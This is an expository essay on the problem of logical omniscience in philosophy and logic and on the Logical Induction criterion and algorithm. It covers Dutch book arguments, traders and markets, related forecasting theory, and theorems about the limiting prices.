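# Logical induction and the earlier literature on logical omniscience

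## Why probability theory demands certainty about logic

Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and at least as confident in each consequence of a statement as in the statement itself. No person comes close to this, but the standard theories of rational belief and of knowledge describe only agents who have it. Since about 1950, philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have looked for theories that fit agents without it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a standard for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and describes an algorithm that meets it.

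Their paper opens with a computer whose program the observer knows. The observer can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may have depended on a coin toss that the observer didn't see, in which case thinking won't help. Or the program may work out whether some far-off digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer hasn't done the calculation. The second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, and which thinking alone could remove. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin very well, but it can't represent uncertainty about the digit.

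### The axioms and a digit of pi

Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence, and they call a set of credences coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. For sentences, there are three axioms:

1. P(A) ≥ 0, for every sentence A.
2. P(A) = 1, if A is a logical truth.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both be true.

The first half of omniscience is simply axiom 2. The other half takes a few lines. B and not-B cannot both be true, and "B or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1; since neither term can be negative, no probability is greater than 1. Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and axiom 3 gives

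P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B).

The left-hand side is at most 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). An agent who obeys the axioms is therefore at least as confident in every consequence of a statement as in the statement itself, however long the proof is.

Probability theory requires sentences that entail each other to receive exactly the same credence. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of the axiom of choice, Zorn's lemma and the well-ordering theorem, three statements of set theory that look quite different but that mathematicians eventually proved equivalent, given the other usual axioms. It is hard to believe that anyone who gave them different credences before the proof was irrational.

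Some writers weaken axiom 2 so that it covers only tautologies, the truths that a truth table can verify. Even the weakened axiom requires certainty about every tautology, including those with 300 sentence letters, whose truth tables have 2^300 rows.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone without a computer will probably give it a credence of about 1/10. But each digit of pi can be found by a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, can prove the result of any such calculation. If the digit is a 7, that follows from axioms the agent already accepts with certainty, so the agent's credence must be 1, as it is for 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the credence must be 0. Either way, 1/10 violates the rules of probability, though nearly everyone would call it sensible.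 This holds even when the calculation is infeasible, as it is for the 10^100th digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They credit him with a weakened form of coherence for reasoners with limited resources, and with observing that credences can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) only if the reasoner is logically omniscient. In 1967 the American statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, pointed out that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi must first compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

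### The Dutch book argument

Much of the case for requiring certainty about logic rests on an argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It starts from the premise that an agent whose credence in H is q should regard q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if H is true, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee the agent a loss.

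Parikh's *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007) gives an example in which Carol assigns credence 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". The last credence is higher than axiom 3 and its consequences allow. An opponent stakes $3 on X and $3 on Y, each to win $7, and $2 against "X or Y", to win $8. If at least one of X and Y happens, the opponent wins at least $7 and loses at most $5. If neither happens, the opponent wins $8 and loses $6. Carol loses at least $2 in every case, even though she thought each bet was fair.

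The same method works against uncertainty about logic. Suppose the digit of pi is a 7 and the agent's credence in this is 0.1. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys a ticket from the agent for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The agent is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. If the digit were a 4, the bookie would instead sell the agent the ticket at the same price and keep the 10 cents. The bookie only needs to know one more theorem than the agent, and doesn't need any extra information about the agent's surroundings.

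According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. No finite set of bets of this kind guarantees a loss to an agent whose credences obey the axioms. Together, the two results mean that an agent is safe from such a loss if and only if it obeys the axioms, which makes omniscience look like something a prudent person would want.

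The argument's weak spot is the word "guarantee". A bookie who has watched a coin land can also take money without risk from someone who hasn't, and nobody concludes that the second person's credence of one half was irrational. The defender of the argument replies that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. That is true, but the agent had no way of knowing it. If a sure loss has to be one that the agent can foresee, the encyclopedia entry points out, then an agent can give some credence to a logical falsehood without facing a sure loss. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, frames this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. Under the argument, credences are irrational if they lose money in every world on some list, and omniscience follows only if the list contains only logically possible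 worlds. Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 that the list should contain whatever the agent has not yet ruled out.

The argument also leads to odd advice if taken literally. Suppose someone must post odds on a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a certain loss, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 may be right and lose her nothing. By the argument's standard, the guess is therefore better than a considered estimate such as 1/10, even though the estimate fits her evidence far better.

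In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published a newer argument, based on accuracy instead of money. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. Pettigrew shows that this argument depends on the list of worlds in the same way. Dogramaci objects that an accurate attitude is different from a rational one, and that a person who has never heard of any proof of Fermat's last theorem would not become more rational by being sure that the theorem is true.

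### The same problem for knowledge

Logicians who study knowledge encountered the problem of omniscience separately, without using probabilities. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed analysing knowledge through possible worlds. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. The entry's example is Zoe, who can hear the yard but cannot see it. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so her information is compatible with two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She therefore knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

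This is a natural account of Zoe. But suppose she knows A and knows "if A then B". Both are true in every world that her information leaves open, so B is too, and by the definition she knows B. A logical truth holds in every world, so she knows all logical truths without needing any information. Parikh points out that, on this analysis, anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, adds that the length of a tautology and the agent's memory and time for reasoning make no difference.

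Both problems arise from treating a sentence as the set of worlds in which it is true. A coherent credence measures that set, and knowledge in Hintikka's sense requires the set to include every world left open. If A entails B, every world where A is true is also one where B is true, so the agent has nothing to work out. *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka, 1989) called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and a grave objection to the whole approach unless it could be avoided. Hintikka's preferred way to avoid it was to allow impossible possible worlds.

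Some examples suggest that people do, in a sense, already know what follows from their knowledge. Parikh begins with Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates leads a slave boy by questions to double the area of a square and concludes that the boy had the answer in him from the start. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, gives a similar example from chess, in which a friend explains why a move loses and the player already knew every step of the explanation. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information in a form they couldn't use to choose a move. If so, a theory of the failure would have to explain how agents store and retrieve what they know, which many formal treatments don't attempt.

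### An ideal, a convenience or a mistake

In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) holds that perfect rationality requires certainty about logic, though people can fall short of this and still be reasonable by ordinary standards. Smithies quotes Richard Foley's objection that knowing every empirical fact would also be an ideal, yet nobody thinks rationality requires it.

Smithies answers that if a demon feeds someone false experiences of the physical world, she can be massively wrong and still perfectly rational. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her, we would say that it has damaged her rationality. David Christensen draws a similar contrast. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry knows the general fact about cubs but has no idea where Kelly is.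 Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen thinks that removing every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, whereas no similar process leads to knowing all the facts.

One objection is that no finite creature could comply with the demand for certainty about logic. Smithies replies that people can be irrational without being able to help it. Patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, are an example.

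A second response to omniscience is to treat it as a harmless false assumption, of the kind any mathematical model contains. Smithies, who rejects this view, compares the assumption to a standard model in ecology that lets the number of animals in a population vary continuously. Pettigrew notes that when a statistician weighs two hypotheses about a coin's bias, anyone who understands the set-up can see how the hypotheses and data are logically related, so assuming omniscience does no damage. It does damage when the ignorance to be modelled is itself logical. In the case of the digit of pi, a model that assumes omniscience leaves out the ignorance about the digit, which is the only thing of interest.

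Dogramaci and Pettigrew reject the demand as a norm for ordinary thinkers, though Pettigrew keeps it for ideal agents with unlimited computing power and storage. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and is given (((p → q) → p) → p), a tautology called Peirce's law. She understands the formula, but surely she may begin in doubt and grow more confident with each row she completes. Dogramaci challenges the word "ideal". A perfectly rational thinker breaks no rule of rationality but need not have boundless memory or speed, just as a perfect singer need not sing infinitely fast. Kelly ought to take an interest in whether a bear is about to attack her, but most logical consequences interest no one, and Gilbert Harman had argued in 1986 that a good reasoner avoids cluttering the mind with them.

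The bear case seems to be weaker evidence than Christensen takes it to be. Kelly misses one short step from two things she has in mind, in a matter of life and death. Her mistake tells us little about missing a step that comes after ten thousand others.

### Too much logic or none

Dogramaci points out that requiring a rational person to accept whatever follows from her beliefs by a single simple inference, such as getting B from A and "if A then B", amounts to requiring logical omniscience. Many people who reject omniscience as a requirement would still accept the rule about simple inferences. But first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") has proof systems in which every step is simple and every consequence can be reached by some chain of steps. Anyone who takes every simple step available to her therefore ends up with all the consequences, so anyone who is not omniscient has failed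 to take some simple step.

Suppose instead that we let in worlds where logic fails, so that an agent's credences are constrained only by the ways she thinks things might be. Dogramaci then has the opposite worry, that any sentence might seem possibly false to somebody, so no one would ever count as irrational under the theory. In a small example of Pettigrew's, an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B", but she hasn't attended to their form. All eight combinations of true and false are open to her, so no credences in the three sentences expose her to a sure loss, even if she is more confident of A than of "A or B".

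Pettigrew denies that this makes the theory empty, because someone who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds in which it is false, and is irrational if she then gives it a credence of one half. But the theory then requires agents to respect only the logic they have already worked out. It gives no grounds for saying that the agent with eight open worlds has missed anything, and it allows her, for no reason, to have a credence of 0.99 that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7.

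## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Logical induction keeps the Dutch book argument's idea that bad credences lose money, but uses a weaker test. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion, credences fail only if some betting strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently would win without limit against them while risking only a limited sum. A single sure loss, like the 90 cents on the digit of pi, does not make them fail.

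### Proofs, prices and traders

Time runs in days, numbered from 1. A deductive process is a program that produces a finite list of sentences, D_n, for each day n. Each list includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The process is slow, so the reasoner needs sensible credences about sentences the process hasn't reached.

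The reasoner's credences on day n form a function P_n, which gives each sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. A computer must be able to produce the sequence P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. The sequence is a "market" because each credence serves as a price. On day n, anyone may buy or sell a share in sentence A for P_n(A) dollars, and the share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false.

Recording a reasoner's credences each day separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when given a long sum of ones. In a spreadsheet of credences with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, the result of the counting appears as a change in credence from one column to the next.

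A trader is a program that writes an order for each day, specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The quantities can be formulas that depend on prices, including that day's prices. A trader may sell shares it doesn't own, taking the price now and owing $1 per share if the sentence is true. One simple trader compares the price of A with the price of not-not-A, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the difference. At prices of 0.50 and 0.60, it buys a tenth of a share in A for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share in not-not-A for 6 cents. The two holdings cancel whether A is true or false, so the trader keeps a cent whatever A is about.

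The criterion considers only efficiently computable traders, which produce their order for day n in time polynomial in n and so can compute for longer on later days. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the framework, that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A narrower class of traders would give a weaker standard that a faster algorithm could meet.

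The quantities in a trader's order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't use the rule "buy one share if the price is below 0.50, and otherwise sell one". It can approximate that rule, for example by buying one share below 0.49, selling one above 0.51, and shifting gradually from buying to selling in between.

Traders must be continuous because arithmetic can express sentences about the market itself. Let X be a sentence that is true exactly when X's own price on day n is below 50 cents. At a price of 40 cents, X is true and each share is worth $1, while at 60 cents, X is false and each share is worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above therefore gains at least 50 cents a share, whatever price the market sets. But a continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the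 market can set that price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe continuity as finite precision, since a small enough change in prices barely changes what a trader does.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

Most of a trader's shares are in sentences that nobody has settled, so its net worth depends on how those sentences turn out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It doesn't have to obey any other logic, and a sentence that begins with "every" or "some" counts as a single unit. A plausible world can therefore make "every number has F" true and "7 has F" false until the deductive process lists the theorem that the first implies the second. Plausibility is easy to check because a truth table shows which combinations of truth values are still plausible for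 any finite set of sentences, whereas no algorithm could check in general whether a combination is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for every such share it has sold short. The trader exploits the market if the values of its net worth, across every day n and every world plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

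Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 100. A trader buys one share a day. On day 99, some plausible worlds still make the sentence false, and in those worlds the trader is down $49.50. From day 100 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is up $50 on day 100 and gains another 50 cents each day after. Its losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

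The lower bound excludes traders that keep raising their stakes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares when a price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits on every batch, but each time it first risks more than it has made so far. Its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market.

The condition on gains is lenient because a trader's net worth must exceed every limit, but may exceed each one in a different plausible world. A trader that spends $1 in total on larger and larger bundles of shares in a sentence as its price keeps falling exploits the market if the sentence is never refuted, even if it is never proved. Shares can also add to net worth without ever paying out. Suppose the deductive process lists "A or B" but will never settle either sentence. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and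 ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once "A or B" is listed, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, explains the criterion as requiring that no polynomial-time trader make unbounded profit at bounded risk. The main theorem in *Logical Induction* is that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. Peano arithmetic therefore has a logical inductor, as does any other theory whose axioms a computer can list.

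### Two sentences that cannot both be true

Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, although the deductive process hasn't shown this yet, and that the market prices them at 0.70 and 0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.30. Its result depends on the world:

| World | Trader owes | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $2 | −$0.70 |
| Only A true | $1 | +$0.30 |
| Only B true | $1 | +$0.30 |
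| Neither true | $0 | +$1.30 |

While the first row is still plausible, the trader may lose 70 cents. Once the deductive process establishes that A and B cannot both be true, that row is ruled out, and the trader has gained at least 30 cents in every remaining plausible world.

This one transaction is enough to make the agent irrational by the classical argument. It does not count as exploitation under the logical induction criterion, because the trader's net worth can never go above $1.30. The criterion has to allow such gains, since restricting the bookie to efficient programs does not rule them out for a single sentence. Whatever the 87,653rd digit of pi is, a very short program can have that digit written into it, and the same is true of any finite list of mathematical facts. If one sure gain were enough for exploitation, some efficient trader would exploit every reasoner who was not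 already certain of everything provable.

If the prices stay at 0.70 and 0.60 after the deduction, the trader can sell another pair every day for a gain of at least 30 cents. A logical inductor must therefore eventually lower the two prices until they add up to at most slightly more than 1. So far, though, the market has only adjusted to what the deductive process has already established.

A long series of pairs has a stronger effect. Let A_1 and B_1, A_2 and B_2, and so on be pairs of mutually exclusive sentences that a program can write out quickly. Suppose their exclusivity is hard to prove, so the deductive process establishes it for pair n only on day 2^n. Suppose also that, for infinitely many n, the market's prices on day n for the two sentences in pair n add up to at least 1.30.

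A trader can then sell the first overpriced pair and wait until the deductive process rules out the world where both sentences are true, which secures a gain of at least 30 cents. It then does the same with the next overpriced pair it meets. Because it has only one pair open at a time, it is never more than 70 cents below what it has already secured. After ten completed rounds it is at least $3 up, and if the eleventh is still open it has at least $2.30 in the worst plausible world. The rounds never end, so its gains have no limit, and it exploits the market.

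A logical inductor therefore can't overprice the pairs by 30 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for 3 cents or any other fixed margin, though a smaller margin yields smaller gains per round. From some point in the series onwards, the prices of pair n must add up to at most slightly more than 1 on day n. If pair 50 comes after that point, its prices meet this limit on day 50, more than a quadrillion days before the deductive process confirms that they should.

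This trader bets on a pattern without proving that the pairs are exclusive. Other traders bet on false patterns, and they lose money or get stuck with a pair that the deductive process never rules out. Traders whose patterns hold can keep making money until they can no longer profit at the market's prices.

The program needs two refinements to be a legitimate trader. First, its order must grow smoothly from nothing to a full share of each sentence as the sum of the prices approaches 1.30. Second, it must determine in polynomial time whether the deductive process has dealt with the last pair, although running that process may take much longer. In a similar proof, Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem by giving the trader a limited number of steps each day to check the earlier lists. This check may detect a deduction very late, but it never detects one that hasn't happened, and the delay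 does no harm because the trader has no deadline.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to find prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even though there are infinitely many such traders and each can react to the prices. It has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker takes one order and looks for prices at which that order gains almost nothing in any world. This is easy when the order trades shares of only one sentence. If the order buys 0.8 − 2p shares at price p (and sells when that number is negative), MarketMaker can set the price at $0.40, where the order neither buys nor sells. If the order buys one share at any price, MarketMaker can set the price at $1, where the buyer can't gain.

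With many sentences, changing one price can change the quantities ordered of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts all the prices together. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the order would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then sets any result above 1 to 1 and any result below 0 to 0. They concede that adding a number of shares to a price is odd.

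The order varies continuously with the prices, so the adjustment does too. The possible prices of k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a cube to itself has at least one point that it maps to itself. At such a point, any sentence the order buys must have a price of $1, because otherwise the adjustment would raise its price, and any sentence the order sells must likewise have a price of $0. Nobody can make money by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the order gains nothing in any world.

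Brouwer's theorem shows that these prices exist but does not give their values, and some may be irrational. MarketMaker instead tries finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the order for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The search must end because any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound. Each check is finite because only the sentences in the order matter. After n days of facing MarketMaker, a trader has gained at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−n) dollars, which is less than $1.

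This handles only one trader, so TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. Because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. A program that hasn't produced a valid order within its limit trades nothing that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else. The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many are active on any one day.

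If the traders' orders were simply added together, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars and scaling down any order that could push the trader's losses past that amount. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some plausible world and places an order that could lose $4 more there. Only $2 remains, so Budgeter halves the order. Budgeter permanently stops a trader from trading once it has used up its budget in even one plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so with a large enough budget Budgeter never changes its orders.

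TradingFirm includes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and gives the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any one version's gains are unlimited, the firm's gains are unlimited too, although the weight makes them grow more slowly. The firm therefore exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

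The full algorithm takes two steps each day. TradingFirm computes its combined order, and then MarketMaker sets the day's prices against that order. The firm's total gains stay below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

MarketMaker does not use the output of the deductive process. It sets prices that limit the traders' combined gains in every world, including worlds that contradict themselves. Only Budgeter uses the deductive process, to decide which worlds count against a trader's budget, though a trader may have its own theorem prover. When the process lists A, worlds where A is false stop counting. Traders that bought A at a low price then have more to spend, while those that sold it have lost money in every remaining world. The algorithm's only outside input is a stream of facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", with no indication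 of what the sentences mean.

The proof guarantees very little over any limited period. Since the firm gains less than $1 and its other members lose at most $2 in total, the version of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader with a budget of $10, this limit is about $3.2 billion, so the algorithm could misprice a simple pattern for a very long time without violating it.

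### Running time

The algorithm's running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave that order open, so the running time cannot be stated. They call it "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not for practical use. The algorithm is slow because the number of truth assignments to check can double with each extra sentence, and because MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force.

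No polynomial-time market can meet the criterion in a theory that can describe computations. Suppose an efficient program could compute the prices for day n, and let X_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could run the program, see whether X_n is true, and place a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order doesn't react to prices, so it satisfies the continuity requirement. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. If it waited for the deductive process to settle each such sentence before betting on another, it would keep its risk small and exploit the market.

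A logical inductor must therefore compute for longer than the traders it withstands. A market that only had to withstand linear-time traders could run faster, but its prices would not reflect patterns that take longer to describe. Running time is separate from the number of days a theorem's price takes to settle close to 1, which no algorithm can compute in advance for every theorem.

### Older games between forecasters and sceptics

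Statisticians and game theorists had developed many of these methods for forecasting weather and other yes-or-no events. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that it rains, for example, on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. In the 1980s A. P. Dawid and David Oakes showed that every deterministic forecasting method fails to be calibrated for some sequence of weather. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the simple example of a place where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The sentence X, which is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, poses the same problem for the market.

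Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found one solution in 1998. A forecaster who picks her forecasts at random, with suitable probabilities, can guarantee calibration whatever the weather. She might announce 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The guarantee holds only if the weather doesn't depend on the forecast she actually draws. A logical inductor can't use this method, because its prices are the output of a known computation and mathematical sentences can refer to them.

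Sham Kakade and Foster found another in 2004, which was to make the test less sharp. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 69.9% as separate from days with a forecast of 70%. If the test instead blends nearby forecasts continuously, a deterministic method can always pass it. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), Vladimir Vovk and co-authors independently proved a version of this result. Foster and Hart derive both kinds of calibration from a single argument, using von Neumann's minimax theorem for the random forecasts and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for the deterministic ones. They add that the deterministic forecasts remain calibrated even if they are public before the weather is decided, and a market is in the same position with a sentence like X.

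The closest precedent for MarketMaker is a betting game in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005). In each round, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function S, which fixes how much he will bet at each possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability p, and Reality reveals an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p). Forecaster looks for a p at which S(p) is zero, so that Skeptic bets nothing. If there is none, then S must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because it is continuous. Forecaster chooses 1 if S is positive and 0 if it is negative. Skeptic's capital then never grows, whatever Reality does. MarketMaker treats an order for one sentence the same way.

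Vovk and colleagues also explain why the counterexample no longer defeats the forecaster. When it rains exactly on the days with a forecast below 50%, the defensive forecasts close in on 50%. They are on the wrong side every time, but by a margin too small to see when the forecasts are read to finite precision. Continuity plays the same role in logical induction, where it is also compared to finite precision.

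Defensive forecasting also has a version of TradingFirm's weighted sum, since it combines many betting strategies into one before defending against it. The quality of the forecasts depends on which strategies are combined. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) works out the defence against a test that only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The resulting rule predicts that each day will be like the day before, which passes the test almost perfectly but is useless for knowing whether it will rain. Logical induction extends the approach to defend against every efficient trader at once.

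Defensive forecasting also takes little computation when it handles one event at a time. If S is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other, Forecaster can check the midpoint, keep the half where the sign changes and repeat. Vovk and colleagues stopped after ten halvings in their experiments. This method doesn't work for a market in many sentences, because the sign of one quantity doesn't indicate which way to move all the prices. Some of the extra computation may be unavoidable. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* reports a 2012 result by Elad Hazan and Kakade that even the weaker, continuous kind of calibration is computationally hard in general, because a method for achieving it could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria of games.

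Forecasting theory had also moved beyond yes-or-no events. A lemma in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, which Akimichi Takemura first obtained in 2004, extends the defence to much larger sets of possible outcomes. Markets had also already been used as learning algorithms. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of a 2012 study by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock of how well a prediction market learns when its participants follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake on a bet.

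Moving from events to all the sentences of a theory changes how bets settle and what traders can test prices against. In Vovk's game, Reality settles each bet before the next round, so Skeptic's capital is a definite number. A bet on a mathematical sentence may stay open for a million days or forever, so a trader's net worth is a range of values over the plausible worlds, and the trader has to stay within its budget in all of them. The sentences are also logically connected, so traders can test prices against one another as well as against outcomes. The trader that sold A at 0.70 and B at 0.60 is guaranteed its 30 cents once the deductive process shows that A and B exclude each other, even if neither is ever proved or refuted.

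## What logical inductors are proved to do, and what they are not

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property, one could describe an efficient trader that would exploit the market. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the prices must have the property. Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of results, either in this way or from one another. Below, P_n(A) is the price of A on day n, and the deductive process enumerates the theorems of a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic.

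### Credences in the limit

The price of every sentence settles down. In symbols, the limit P_∞(A) = lim P_n(A) exists for every A. Suppose instead that the price of A kept falling below 40 cents and kept rising above 60. A trader could buy one share whenever it held none and the price was below 40 cents, then sell it the next time the price passed 60. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents, whatever A is about. Because the trader never holds more than one share, it never risks more than 40 cents, and its gains have no limit. (The legitimate version buys and sells gradually as the price moves, to satisfy the continuity requirement.)

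The limiting prices are also coherent:

- If the theory proves A, then P_∞(A) = 1.
- If the theory refutes A, then P_∞(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B exclude each other, then P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

If a theorem's price levelled off below $1, traders could keep buying it, just as they could with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman implies that prices meeting these conditions define a probability distribution over all complete, consistent extensions of the theory. A logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient about its theory in the limit.

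A program can easily become certain of every theorem in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and raising a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues point this out, and add that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. They see logical induction's main appeal as how early its credences become reasonable.

The limit is also non-dogmatic: if the theory neither proves nor refutes A, then P_∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards zero, for example, a trader could exploit the market by spending $1 in total on larger and larger bundles of shares in A. A stronger version covers infinite lists of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. The limit gives a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, provided that they are consistent with the theory and a computer can enumerate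 them. If each axiom had an independent probability of one half, that joint probability would be zero.

Another theorem compares the limit with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which describes an ideal forecaster of sequences of bits. In this theory, M(s) is the probability that a computer that can run any program will print output beginning with the string s when random coin tosses determine its program. The tosses produce any given short program more often than any given long one, so M gives more probability to strings with simple patterns. Some programs print s and then nothing more, so the probabilities of "s then 0" and "s then 1" can add up to less than M(s). Mathematicians therefore call M a universal semimeasure rather than a measure, the term for an ordinary probability distribution, and no algorithm can compute it.

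To make the comparison, add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and let P_∞(s) be the limiting price of the claim that their truth values spell out s. Then some constant C > 0 satisfies

P_∞(s) ≥ C × M(s), for every string s.

The limit P_∞ dominates the semimeasure M, meaning that it gives every pattern at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that M, Solomonoff's forecaster, gives it. M does not dominate the limit, because the limit gives positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic and M gives that set probability zero. The theorem concerns P_∞, which the prices approach but no algorithm computes.

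### Ahead of the proofs

The result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction concerns how soon a logical inductor assigns high probability to theorems. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems A_1, A_2, A_3, ... in polynomial time, then P_n(A_n) → 1, where P_n(A_n) is the probability the inductor assigns to A_n on day n. This holds even if the proofs are arbitrarily long.

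Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory can't prove this in general. Each single case can be proved by running the program on that input. For all large enough n, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1, even if the run won't finish until day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

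The theorem also covers schedules other than the nth sentence on the nth day, because a program that can list the theorems quickly can also quickly list every second one, or only those in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The price of A_(n²) is therefore also close to $1 by day n, for large enough n. Prices come to reflect relations between sentences in the same way. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and nobody can yet tell which three, the seven prices come to add up to about $3.

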